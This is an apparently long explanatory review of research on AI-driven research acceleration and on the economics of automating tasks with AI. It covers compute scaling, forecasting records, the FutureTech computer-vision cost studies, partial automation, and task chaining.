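software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast with fixed compute, or ten times as fast if research compute also grows tenfold. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

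The formula may overstate how much automation would speed up progress, since it allows labour to replace experiments without limit. If researchers have already tried every idea that their computers can test, a million more AI researchers would only add untested ideas. But the formula may also understate the effect, because a better researcher can choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. Work on training data may be particularly suitable for automation. Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in data came from changes that an automated researcher could simply try and measure.

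Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, takes up Gundlach and colleagues' argument directly. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on this ratio:

r = growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement produces a larger one, and peters out if r is below 1. Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods inflate r, since some of the measured efficiency growth came from larger training runs. But he expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow between measurements.

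In a made-up example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company tries the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP. Matching that smaller model with the old methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

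This correction is much smaller than the one for the eleven years from LSTMs to modern transformers, and measuring every few months would shrink it further, but with a gap of a year it is not negligible. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the gain by about 24% on a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant scale for growth rates. An r of 1.2 would become 0.9, below the threshold of 1. Whether scale dependence prevents an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how far r starts above 1. Only the companies have the data to find out, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

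Even people who expect an intelligence explosion think that compute affects its timing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), who helped write *AI 2027*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year.

Automation therefore seems more likely to change the link between compute and progress than to break it. The size of the final training run already matters less than the slowdown argument assumed. The total compute a company can use for experiments still matters a great deal, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Forecasters and regulators who follow only the largest training runs may miss an acceleration.

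### How cautious forecasts have done

Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on arguments for a slowdown. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

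Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

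FutureTech's papers on algorithms made no dated predictions for Todd to score, but the group's early work erred in the same direction. In 2020 the group projected the cost of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, and within two years it had to cut that projection a hundredfold.

Todd's results cover only eighteen months, and compute grew quickly throughout. They therefore cannot show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, the case that most concerns Gundlach and colleagues. Their work is a good reason to forecast slower progress if a war over Taiwan or an international agreement freezes the supply of chips, but a weak reason to predict a slowdown while new chip capacity is still growing 2.5-fold a year.

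## When does it cost less to automate a task than to pay a person?

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't show whether firms will pay for it. Neither do exposure studies, which also mix tasks that AI could take over with tasks where it could only help. Svanberg and colleagues cite an estimate that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks, but it doesn't include when this would happen or what it would cost. The only earlier study they knew of that estimated adoption put it anywhere between 4% and 55%. Some newer measures include cost. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can do a meaningful share of it at an "effective cost".

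*Beyond AI Exposure*, published in January 2024, examines when an American firm would save money by building a computer-vision system to do tasks in which a worker looks at something and judges it. At the costs of the time, firms would have saved money by automating tasks that accounted for 23% of the pay for such work. The study estimates the cost of specialised image-recognition models that each firm fine-tunes on its own pictures, and does not cover the general-purpose models that now accept images along with text. Thompson explained in MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact* that the group chose vision because researchers already had good models of its costs.

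### Which tasks count

O*NET lists almost 20,000 tasks and links them to about 2,000 work activities, such as "inspect items for damage or defects". The researchers picked 190 activities that a vision system might do, read the 1,922 resulting pairs of task and activity, and kept 420. Of those, 414 occur in American businesses outside farming.

The researchers left out driving and flying, which need much more than vision. They also left out reading gauges, because connecting a gauge to a computer costs a firm less than pointing a camera at it. They excluded a costume attendant's check of how costumes look on stage because the standard changes with every production.

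The paper covers 420 tasks, which Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, place in 263 occupations. Rai (2024), in *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs*, and Thompson and Saccocio, in their November 2026 commentary, say it covers about 1,000 tasks in 800 occupations.

### How accurate the system must be

The researchers ran an online survey asking people who knew each job for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. They averaged nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the work, so they used the other tasks' average of 92% accuracy.

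Asking people who know the work is better than asking AI experts to guess about jobs they have never done. But few workers count their mistakes, and Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have included errors from other parts of the job. The model includes only systems that reach the required accuracy, on the grounds that an employer would dismiss a person who fell below it.

### What such a system costs

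The cost of accuracy comes from an earlier model by the same group. Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*, fitted a formula to 48 published results and eight projects by IBM clients. For a system that starts from a pre-trained model and sorts images into categories, it is roughly:

log₁₀(error) = −0.81 − 0.12 × log₁₀(images) + 0.61 × complexity

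Complexity compares the task with sorting pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which scores 1. Telling fresh ingredients from spoiled ones involves only two categories and scores 0.1 if both are equally common. At an invented price of 50 cents per labelled image, the formula gives these costs for a two-category task:

| Required accuracy | Images needed | Cost of images |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 800 | $400 |
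| 95% | 40,000 | $20,000 |
| 98% | 80 million | $40 million |

Halving the error takes about 320 times as many images, so a small difference in the accuracy a job requires can decide whether automation is affordable. The model is also least reliable when a job requires high accuracy, because its formula is based on results no higher than 95%, and about 40% of the vision tasks need more than that.

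Thompson and colleagues tested the formula on six other results from IBM and its clients, and judged that it did reasonably well on all but one. In one test, Boston Scientific had an error rate of 1% with 61,000 images, and the formula predicted 4%. That difference is large in terms of data, because by the same formula, cutting the error rate from 4% to 1% takes tens of thousands of times as many images. In the worst case, the formula predicted an error rate of 1%, but the real system's was 45%. The formula can therefore be badly wrong about the data costs of a single project. Svanberg and colleagues tried two other scaling curves and report no substantial change in their overall result, although they list the extrapolation as a limitation.

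The price of an image varies by task. A hospital already stores X-rays with their diagnoses, while a hairdresser keeps no record of finished haircuts. The researchers used a survey to find out what records existed and how expensive it would be to collect the missing ones, then converted the answers into prices from $0 to $31.25 per image.

Training costs much less than data. In the earlier model's worked example, a firm with 51,000 images needs another 149,000 to reach 96.5% accuracy. The images cost $93,423 and the training $9,611. That training figure is far too high, because the example assumes a price per operation about a million times the cloud price in *Beyond AI Exposure*. At that paper's price, the training would cost about one cent. The calculation also undercounts the operations, since image networks use most of their parameters many times per picture, but correcting this would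 raise the cost only to about a dollar.

*The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (Svanberg, 2023), an early draft of the study, identified data as the main cost. In the published version, engineers are the largest expense for many tasks. Building a system takes six months and costs $1,765,000, and upkeep costs $242,840 a year. About four fifths of the building cost pays for six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each. The researchers applied these figures to every task, although the figures came from a single project, which forecast demand from past data and involved no images.

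Running the system costs very little. The study assumes an hour of rented chip time, at about 40 cents, for every hour of human work the system replaces. This is more chip time than the system would need, since the study calculates that the chip could classify almost 14,000 images a second.

### A bakery and a factory

The researchers compared the cost of automating a task with the wages saved across everyone in the firm who does it. They based the task's share of each worker's pay on O*NET's ratings of the task's importance, not on hours worked. They assumed that a system lasts five years and discounted future costs and savings by 5% a year.

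The paper's example is a small bakery with five bakers, who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6% of their work, so automating it could save at most $14,400 a year. The paper's calculation ends there because no custom vision system costs so little. The table below completes the calculation with the study's engineering and running costs, and repeats it for an industrial bakery with 500 bakers. It uses $48,000 as the full cost of employing a baker, and assumes that the system needs 95% accuracy and a new set of 40,000 images every year, at 50 cents per image. The 500 bakers, the accuracy and the price per image are invented.

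| Over five years, in today's money | 5 bakers | 500 bakers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $65,000 | $6.55 million |
| Building the system | $1.77 million | $1.77 million |
| Upkeep by engineers | $1.10 million | $1.10 million |
| Images | $0.11 million | $0.11 million |
| Computing | $800 | $78,000 |
| Total cost of the system | $2.98 million | $3.06 million |

The small bakery would spend 46 times what it saved, while the factory would save about $3.5 million more than it spent. In the study, the minimum viable scale, where automating costs the same as paying people, is about 230 bakers.

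Few firms employ that many people on one task. The researchers had no data on how many people in each firm do each job, so they assumed that every occupation makes up a tenth of the staff at a firm with one site, and less at firms with more sites. On that assumption, a firm with 230 bakers has at least 2,300 employees. Bakers make up more than a tenth of the staff at a bread factory, so the study probably underestimates how much specialised firms would automate.

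### The 23% result

Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison for all 414 tasks and for firms of every size. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in American non-farm businesses, and those worth automating accounted for 0.4%. Of all jobs, 36% included at least one vision task, and 8% included at least one worth automating.

Vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of any occupation, so most of the job would remain even where automating them saved money. MIT CSAIL therefore overstated the result when it said AI could sensibly replace people in about a quarter of the jobs where vision is a key part of the work.

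The savings were concentrated in retail, transport and health care, and in very large firms. A company with 5,000 employees is larger than 99.9% of American firms, but it could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even at a company the size of Walmart, 15% of vision work would not be worth automating, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings.

The result changes little under different assumptions. When the researchers varied one cost at a time, for example by cutting engineering costs by 80% or halving the price of data, the share worth automating never rose above 33%. It rose to 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and a small team that builds the system for $165,000 and maintains it for $122,840 a year. Even then, the small bakery would pay about $720,000 over five years to save $65,000.

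Much vision work is scattered in small amounts across many firms. Some tasks would not justify a system that cost $1,000, while others would justify one that cost more than $100 million. Each tenfold fall in a system's cost therefore makes only a limited additional share of the work worth automating.

Svanberg and colleagues also compared their measures with unemployment records from 2010 to 2020. Two measures, exposure to computer vision and a score for how close tasks were to being worth automating, together explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk, slightly more than the best older measure (10.7%). This is weak support for the cost model. The test combines the two measures, so it cannot show how much the cost estimates add, and occupations with many vision tasks probably differ in other ways that affect unemployment.

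### How quickly the share could grow

The study projects the share forward from 2022 in two ways. In one, the whole cost of a system falls by a fixed percentage each year:

| Yearly fall in cost | Vision work worth automating |
|---|---|
| 10% | Still less than half by 2042 |
| 20% | Takes decades to become widespread |
| 50% | Half by 2026, but still not all by 2042 |

The price of computing was falling by about 22% a year, but computing makes up less than 3% of the total cost in the factory example, so engineers and data would also have to become cheaper for that cost to fall much.

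If costs fell by 50% a year, firms would automate 6% to 8% of vision work a year at the peak. The researchers compare that with the 11% of American private-sector jobs that disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019, usually replaced by others, and conclude that displacement will be gradual. Their comparison excludes the 23% of vision work that was already worth automating at the start, which they expected to cause a significant shock.

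The other projection assumes that a supplier builds one system and sells its use to many firms, an arrangement called AI as a service. If each task had one system serving the whole American economy, 88% of vision work would be worth automating. Having one system per industry would still make most of that work worth automating.

The researchers doubted that this would happen soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans, firms may refuse to share their images, and winning each customer takes effort. They simulated suppliers whose reach grew by a fixed percentage each year. At 20% a year, much of the work would be worth automating within a decade, but at 5% that would take several decades.

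### What has changed since 2024

General-purpose models have weakened the assumption that each task needs its own trained system. A bakery can now photograph its ingredients, send the pictures to a model that someone else has built, and pay by the token. As an invented example, suppose a camera and simple software cost $5,000 to install and $2,000 a year to maintain, and the tokens cost $100 a year. The total over five years would be $15,500, compared with $65,000 in wages. The bakery would then automate the check if the model were accurate enough and the bakers had something useful to do with the time saved.

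In the study's terms, this is AI as a service for many tasks at once. It has spread much faster than 5% to 20% a year. Thompson and Saccocio accept that such models lower the fixed-cost barrier.

Svanberg and colleagues thought general models were unlikely to replace specialised ones altogether. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted to identify its industrial parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer was likely to have pictures of every part. A firm can now give a general-purpose model some reference pictures along with the question, which may make training unnecessary, but someone still has to collect the pictures and test the answers. The researchers also expected rising training costs to slow progress in general vision models. They based this on the group's 2020 projections, which the group had since cut a hundredfold for ImageNet.

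Running costs, by contrast, have risen. An agent working through a long task can use far more than 40 cents of computing an hour. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes heavy users with token bills above $150,000 a month and reports that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. A firm can no longer treat the cost of running a model as negligible. But these bills do not show that AI costs more than a person for the same work, because these programmers often run several agents at once and produce more code than they could alone.

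The 23% is therefore an estimate for custom vision systems at 2022 and 2023 costs. It is probably too low for tasks that a general-purpose model can do without further training, and is little guide to tasks that still need that training. Cheaper starting models do not guarantee a higher share. Li and colleagues assume that firms start from such models and can automate part of a task, yet find that the work worth automating at the level of the firm accounts for only about 11% of exposed pay.

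### Benefits beyond wages

A firm may also want AI because it works better or faster than people. The study counts only saved wages as a benefit, and assumes that a system does the job only as well as a qualified worker. Svanberg and colleagues argue that this still correctly predicts when automation becomes worthwhile, because higher accuracy is so expensive that a system as good as a person will be worth buying before a better one is. As a check, they doubled the value of every system's work, which raised the share worth automating from 23% to 30%.

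That check assumes that the benefit is proportional to wages, but it often isn't. Suppose spoiled flour could lead to a $1 million recall, and a camera lowers the yearly chance of a recall by one percentage point. That is worth $10,000 a year, compared with $14,400 in wages for the whole task. It would not pay for a $3 million system, but it could justify a cheap one. A missed tumour can kill a patient, so better accuracy in reading medical scans may be worth far more than the wages for reading them.

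The researchers also assume that each task needs its own system, although one system could often do several. They mention that a doctor and a nurse may both read the same X-rays. If one system could do ten checks as valuable as the bakers' inspection, with no extra engineering or data, the number of bakers needed to break even would fall from 230 to about 23. The assumption matters even more for general-purpose models, which firms buy because they can do many things. The figure of 230 could also be too low if the inspection is hard to separate from the bakers' other tasks.

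New firms could organize their work around AI instead of fitting it into existing jobs. Svanberg and colleagues expected vision systems to have little effect on which firms succeed, because vision tasks are a small part of most firms' costs. That expectation is reasonable for tasks that make up 1.6% of pay, but less so for a technology that can affect half of all tasks. A new bread company might have cameras inspect every delivery, so that bakers never check the flour. The researchers compare such changes to the spread of electricity and leave them out of the model, which they intend only for decisions in the short to medium term.

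## How do scale of use and partial automation change that calculation?

The estimate that 23% of vision work was worth automating assumes that automation is a yes-or-no choice that each firm makes for itself. Two later FutureTech papers relax these assumptions. One works out how fixed costs affect firms of different sizes and the whole economy, and the other models firms that can automate only part of a task.

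### A fixed cost for every task

Economists usually compare a machine's marginal cost with a wage. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, add a fixed cost of fine-tuning for each task. Let w be the cost of a unit of work done by people, m the marginal cost of having AI do it, and F the fixed cost. AI is then cheaper above a minimum viable scale, when the volume of work, q, satisfies:

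q > F / (w − m)

Suppose that an inspection costs $1 if a person does it and 1 cent if AI does it, and that fine-tuning the AI costs $99,000. The firm breaks even at 100,000 inspections. Free computing would lower the break-even point only to 99,000, while halving the cost of fine-tuning would lower it to 50,000. A firm with 40,000 inspections should therefore keep paying people, even though AI is a hundred times cheaper per inspection.

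Lashkari and colleagues estimate that scale explains about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage over people across vision tasks. In an earlier draft, from March 2026, Lashkari, Li, Qiu and Thompson estimated the share at about three quarters.

The paper has changed several times since its first draft in March 2025. *AI, Scale, and Task-Based Theories of Automation*, a working paper from July 2026, is probably the same work under a new title. In November 2026 MIT Sloan described a new paper by the same four people and linked to a web address that still contained the old title.

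The model starts from the share of American firms that used computer vision in 2023 and assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper at recent rates. It projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of all employees, will use the technology by 2035. (The match with the earlier 23% is a coincidence.) These figures imply that the average adopter will have about five times as many employees as the average non-adopter.

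The model also projects how easily firms will replace labour with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of AI to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If the price of AI halves and the elasticity is 2, firms use four times as much AI per worker and spend twice as much on it relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much AI per worker, and spending on AI relative to wages falls by 29%.

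Lashkari and colleagues find that the elasticity starts above one and later drops below it. At first, many tasks are close to the break-even volume, so a small fall in the price of computing moves a lot of work to AI. Later, AI already does most of the tasks that suit it, so cheaper computing mainly lowers their cost. Labour's share of income therefore falls and then recovers.

The projected effect on total output is much less settled. An earlier version put the increase at about 18% by 2075, according to an abstract on OxTalks, a listing of talks at Oxford University. The March 2026 draft put it at 7%, or roughly 0.13% a year, and the abstract of the May version gives no figure.

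Even 7% looks high for computer vision. Svanberg and colleagues found that vision tasks make up 1.6% of pay, so automating all of them at no cost would free only 1.6% of labour. The difference may come partly from a broader definition of vision work in the Oxford abstract. It counts 1,920 vision tasks, almost exactly the number of candidates that Svanberg and colleagues examined before narrowing the list to 420.

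### What accuracy costs

To estimate fixed costs, Lashkari and colleagues fine-tuned vision models and fitted a scaling law to the results. Li and colleagues, an overlapping team, describe an experiment of this kind in detail in their paper on partial automation. They trained a vision model on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then fine-tuned it to tell apart 2, 10, 100 or 500 of the others. They also varied the number of images per category from 13 to 1,300 and the size of the model from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. That made 80 combinations, with 50 observations of each. They fitted this formula:

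loss = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

D is the number of images, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. As in the group's earlier cost formula, each gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

They then compared a small fine-tuning run with one that used four times as many images and 100 times as much computation. With two categories, the system could take over 80% of the work after the small run and 91% after the larger one. With 500 categories, the share rose from 35% to 75%. These shares assume that the finished work has to be perfect, so they would be higher for a job that tolerates some mistakes.

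The formula is reliable only within the range of the experiment. Its fitted G is negative, so with enough data and computation the predicted loss would fall below zero, which is impossible. Li and colleagues warn against extending the formula far beyond their data.

### Choosing how much to automate

A firm in this model picks the accuracy that minimises its total cost:

total cost = wages × (1 − δ × r) + cost of the AI system

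Here δ is the share of the task that is visual, and r, the labour substitution ratio, is the proportion of the visual work that AI takes over. The firm automates fully if r is 1 and partially if r is between 0 and 1.

To calculate r, Li and colleagues measure a task's complexity by its entropy, the uncertainty that a worker has to remove:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the probability of each possible answer and the sum covers all of them. Two equally likely answers give an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Five hundred give 6.21, so identifying one of 500 species is about nine times as complex as telling fresh flour from spoiled.

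An AI system leaves some uncertainty, which its loss measures. So does a competent worker, who makes occasional mistakes. The substitution ratio is the fraction of the worker's job that the system has done:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

It cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues assume that a worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty left to remove. They cite psychological experiments from the 1950s in which people's reaction times rose linearly with entropy. But those people made quick choices in a laboratory, and the result may not apply to a zoologist's working day.

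The prices in this example are invented. A firm pays people $1 million over five years for a purely visual check with two equally likely answers, and requires 98% accuracy. An AI system costs $300,000 to build and maintain, plus $20,000 for data and training to reach 90% accuracy. Each halving of the error rate multiplies the data and training cost by five. The system's stated confidence always matches its accuracy, so the remaining entropy is 0.199 at 95% accuracy and 0.098 at the required 98%. At 95% accuracy, r is therefore (0.693 − 0.199) / (0.693 − 0.098), or 0.83.

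| Accuracy of the AI system | Work it takes over | Remaining wages | Cost of the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 80% | 32% | $676,000 | $304,000 | $980,000 |
| 90% | 62% | $382,000 | $320,000 | $702,000 |
| 95% | 83% | $169,000 | $400,000 | $569,000 |
| 97.5% | 97% | $32,000 | $800,000 | $832,000 |
| 98% | 100% | $0 | $1,139,000 | $1,139,000 |

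The cheapest option for this task is a system that is about 95% accurate, with people doing the remaining 17% of the work. Full automation would cost more than using no AI, so a study that compared only those two options would have found the task not worth automating.

If 20 such firms share one system, the 98% system becomes cheaper than the 95% one. Each firm pays about $57,000 with the 98% system, compared with $189,000 for the 95% system and its remaining wages. Raising accuracy from 95% to 98% costs the same in total however many firms share the system, but with 20 firms it saves 20 times as much in wages.

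The example also shows a weakness of the substitution ratio. If the system is equally confident about every item, a worker would have to recheck all of them to find the 5% it got wrong. The 83% saving is realistic only if the system is confident about most items and flags the doubtful ones. Li and colleagues cite a study that favours letting AI decide the cases it is confident about and having people decide the rest. In another experiment they cite, showing AI predictions to radiologists did not always improve the radiologists' accuracy.

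### What the survey and the model found

Li and colleagues set the required accuracy from a survey of 3,778 people, in two rounds in July and November 2023. The respondents, whom they call domain experts, were American adults recruited online who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the job. Each task received at least five answers, and ten on average. Respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes on the task, and how often someone would be wrong if they guessed blindfolded.

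The language model GPT-4o then estimated how many checks each task involves, how many possible answers each check has, and how much of the task is visual. Five researchers reviewed the results. The more checks a task involves, the more accurate each one must be to keep the same overall error rate. Inspecting a truck takes about 20 checks, so to keep the error rate for the whole inspection at 10%, each check can fail only about 0.5% of the time.

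Some of the estimates are doubtful. For example, the published data list only one possible answer for the airport screeners' task of watching for dangerous people whose pictures are posted at checkpoints. That would give the task an entropy of zero, even though recognising a face in a crowd is not trivial.

The results depend overwhelmingly on how many firms share a system:

| Who shares a system | Full automation | Partial automation | Total share of vision pay saved |
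|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

The single-firm total is less than half of the earlier 23%, even though firms now have an extra option, because the new study is stricter. It requires the accuracy of a typical worker, while the earlier study accepted the accuracy of the worst worker who would still count as qualified. It also counts only the visual part of each task, includes the cost of a separate classifier for each check, and raises the engineering cost to $2.14 million plus $295,000 a year to reflect higher pay.

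The paper also appears to overestimate the cost of training. Its published cost coefficient gives about $19 million for a model with 5 million parameters and a million training steps, while its other assumptions about chips, rents and retraining give roughly $120,000 for one classifier. The paper also lists the chip's speed as 4 × 10^12 operations an hour, but such a chip performs that many in a second. If the main results use the higher figure, they overstate the cost of accuracy and probably exaggerate how often a single firm would stop at partial automation.

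Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only if each system is used within a single firm. When firms share systems, full automation almost completely replaces partial automation. Sharing within an industry group is enough to raise the total to 96.7%, and where partial automation remains at that level, the systems do 93.4% of the visual work on average.

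Complex tasks are the main exception. Visual tasks take up about 13% of a zoologist's time, and even with systems shared across an industry, AI would take over less than half of that, all through partial automation. Airport screeners choose among far fewer answers, and AI would take over nearly all of the 24% of their time spent on visual tasks. Across the whole economy, vision systems would replace work that accounts for less than 4% of pay, even if every firm shared them.

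### The last mile

Whether firms can share a system depends on how similar their needs are. In their Brookings paper *The last mile problem in AI*, Fleming, Li and Thompson argue that adapting a general model to one firm's work can cost so much that automation may not be worthwhile even when such a model exists. A firm has to collect its own examples, test the system on them and connect it to its other software.

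They compare this with earlier business software, which also had high fixed costs. Between 2009 and 2018, 250 firms accounted for 85% of what American companies spent developing their own software. AI adoption looked similar when they wrote. Fewer than 6% of firms used it, but those firms employed 18% of workers.

That 6% is still far more than the single-firm model predicts. In Li and colleagues' calculation, more than 99.99% of firms automate no vision work if each has to build its own system. The 6% covers other kinds of AI too, but many of those firms probably bought a product someone else had built, so the single-firm model poorly describes how most small firms get AI.

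Fleming, Li and Thompson describe a diamond-grading tool as one example of a shared product. They expect the savings from scale to favour a few large platforms and warn that regulators may have to deal with natural monopolies, markets in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

### Models bought by the token

Language models bought by the token are closer to the economy-wide case than to the single-firm one. The customer still pays a fixed cost for the remaining last-mile work, such as writing instructions, connecting the model to company records and testing the output. A small firm can skip much of this work by having its staff use a chatbot.

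If that remaining cost were negligible, AI should by now be doing most of the tasks it can do well enough. Workers use AI for many tasks, but few tasks have a majority of workers using it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 40% of job tasks, while the share of tasks in which at least half of workers use it is under 3%. These figures count users, not hours saved, so they can't show how much of each task AI has taken over.

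Price does not seem to be the main obstacle either. In an August 2026 New York Fed survey, reported on its blog Liberty Street Economics, firms that had not adopted AI cited cost less often than any other reason. More than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the skills to use AI effectively.

This counts against a narrow version of the fixed-cost argument, in which small firms cannot afford to build a model. It fits the last-mile argument better, because adapting a system includes finding skilled staff and making the system accurate enough. But the survey asked why firms don't use AI at all. A firm that pays for a few chatbot subscriptions counts as an adopter, even if automating its invoices is still too expensive.

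The findings on partial automation should apply to language models better than the findings on scale, for a reason the vision studies don't cover. A firm that fine-tunes a vision model pays for accuracy mostly in advance, so a larger firm can justify more of it, whereas a firm that uses a language model can pay for accuracy with each use, by choosing a more expensive model or letting it reason for longer. Suppose a person takes $5 of time to handle a claim. A cheap model costs 10 cents a claim and leaves $1 of work for a person, for a total of $1.10, while a model good enough to work alone costs $3. The cheap model with a person's help is the better choice whether the firm has a thousand claims or ten million.

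Falling prices can reverse that choice for both firms at once. If the price of the better model drops tenfold in a year, it costs 30 cents a claim and neither firm needs a person's help. How long partial automation lasts therefore depends on how quickly reliable performance gets cheaper and how reliable language models are at real work.

The entropy measure is harder to apply to written work, because contracts and marketing plans aren't chosen from a fixed list of answers, as a vision system's outputs are. The time a person needs to check a draft also depends on its length and on how easy its mistakes are to spot. A long report with one wrong figure may take as long to check as one with ten.

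### Linking automated steps

Checking is central to a different theory of automation, set out by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They argue that the gains from AI depend on how tasks follow one another, whereas FutureTech's models treat the automation of each task as a separate decision. Demirer and colleagues model production as a sequence of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the final result.

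Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses the data, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could have AI do the three middle steps as a chain and check only the report. Adding another step to the chain requires no extra check, but it makes the chain more likely to fail.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change who does a step. Suppose AI does the analysis and the report as a chain, and the data scientist spends 20 minutes on each attempt, instructing the AI and checking its work. A failed attempt has to start again. If AI succeeds at each of the two steps 90% of the time, the chain works 81% of the time and takes 20 / 0.81, or about 25 minutes, on average. Fetching the data by hand takes another 10 minutes. AI fetches the data correctly 80% of the time, but instructing it and checking that step separately would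 take 15 minutes an attempt, or about 19 on average, so the person should keep the step if it is considered alone.

If the firm adds data fetching to the AI chain, however, the chain succeeds 65% of the time and takes about 31 minutes. This adds only 6 minutes, while fetching the data by hand takes 10, so AI should do it, even though a model that evaluates each task separately would assign it to a person.

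The same numbers show why automation might come in jumps. The firm does better to keep fetching data manually if AI's success rate at that step is below about 71%, so an improvement from 50% to 70% changes nothing, but one from 70% to 72% moves the whole step to AI. When AI improves at many steps at once, firms may suddenly find it worthwhile to redesign whole jobs. Demirer and colleagues add that the returns to better AI can fall before they rise.

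The evidence combines O\*NET's tasks with ratings of their exposure to AI and data from Anthropic on how people use its models. In these data, the steps people do with AI tend to be next to each other. People in occupations whose exposed steps are scattered use AI for fewer of them. When similar steps occur in different occupations, people more often use AI for a step if they also use it for the neighbouring ones. This last finding is the most persuasive because it compares similar steps in different workflows.

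But the researchers had a GPT model generate the order of the steps for each occupation rather than observing it, so steps may seem adjacent because they sound alike. Workers in some occupations may also be keener on AI, which would make their AI-assisted steps appear together even if chaining saved them nothing.

The theory also assumes that checking a report takes the same effort whether or not AI fetched the data. But a data scientist who did not choose the data may take longer to notice that it covers the wrong year, or may miss the mistake. Chains should therefore save the most where the final result exposes earlier mistakes, as when a program can be tested.

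The two approaches fit different kinds of work. A baker checks the flour between steps done by hand, so there is little to link that check to, and FutureTech's task-by-task calculation is reasonable. Much office work is a series of steps on the same computer, so the calculation probably underestimates how much of it firms can automate. Scale still matters for these chains of steps because AI needs the right information and connections at each one. Setting those up is another last-mile cost, which a firm can recover much more easily if it runs the same chain thousands of times than if it runs it twice a year.

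## How well do language models do real work tasks, and is progress sudden or gradual?

How much of a job a firm can give a language model depends on how often the model's work is good enough to use. In the FutureTech study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to grade AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The preliminary version, from March 2026, used 17,205 ratings covering more than 3,000 tasks. The July version uses more data from the same survey, with 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

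The title refers to two patterns of progress, which differ in how AI's success rate on a task depends on how long the task takes a person. In a crashing wave, models nearly always succeed at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail at longer ones. Better models raise that length, so people whose tasks were just too long for earlier models see AI go from useless to reliable in a short time. In a rising tide, models do nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones, and better models raise the success rate for all lengths at once.

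The researchers fitted this formula:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(T) + δ × R

T is how many minutes the task takes a person, and R is the model's release date, in years. β is the slope of the curve, and δ is how much it rises when the release date is one year later.

They also offer a reason why the slope might vary. They assume that one fatal error ruins a chain of steps, and that the number of steps grows as T^γ. How many steps a model completes before such an error varies from case to case, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. Then:

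β = −γ / σ

The curve is steep if long tasks contain much longer chains than short ones and the length of chain the model can complete doesn't vary widely; otherwise it is flat.

### How the survey worked

GPT-4 classified 11,768 of O*NET's 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios of about 150 words for each of these tasks. It also checked that every scenario represented a meaningful part of the task, needed only text as output and contained all the necessary information.

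In one task, which raters thought would take five minutes, a restaurant's till has failed and someone has to write out three bills for one table, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. In another, which they thought would take a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer's staff on a budget of $150,000.

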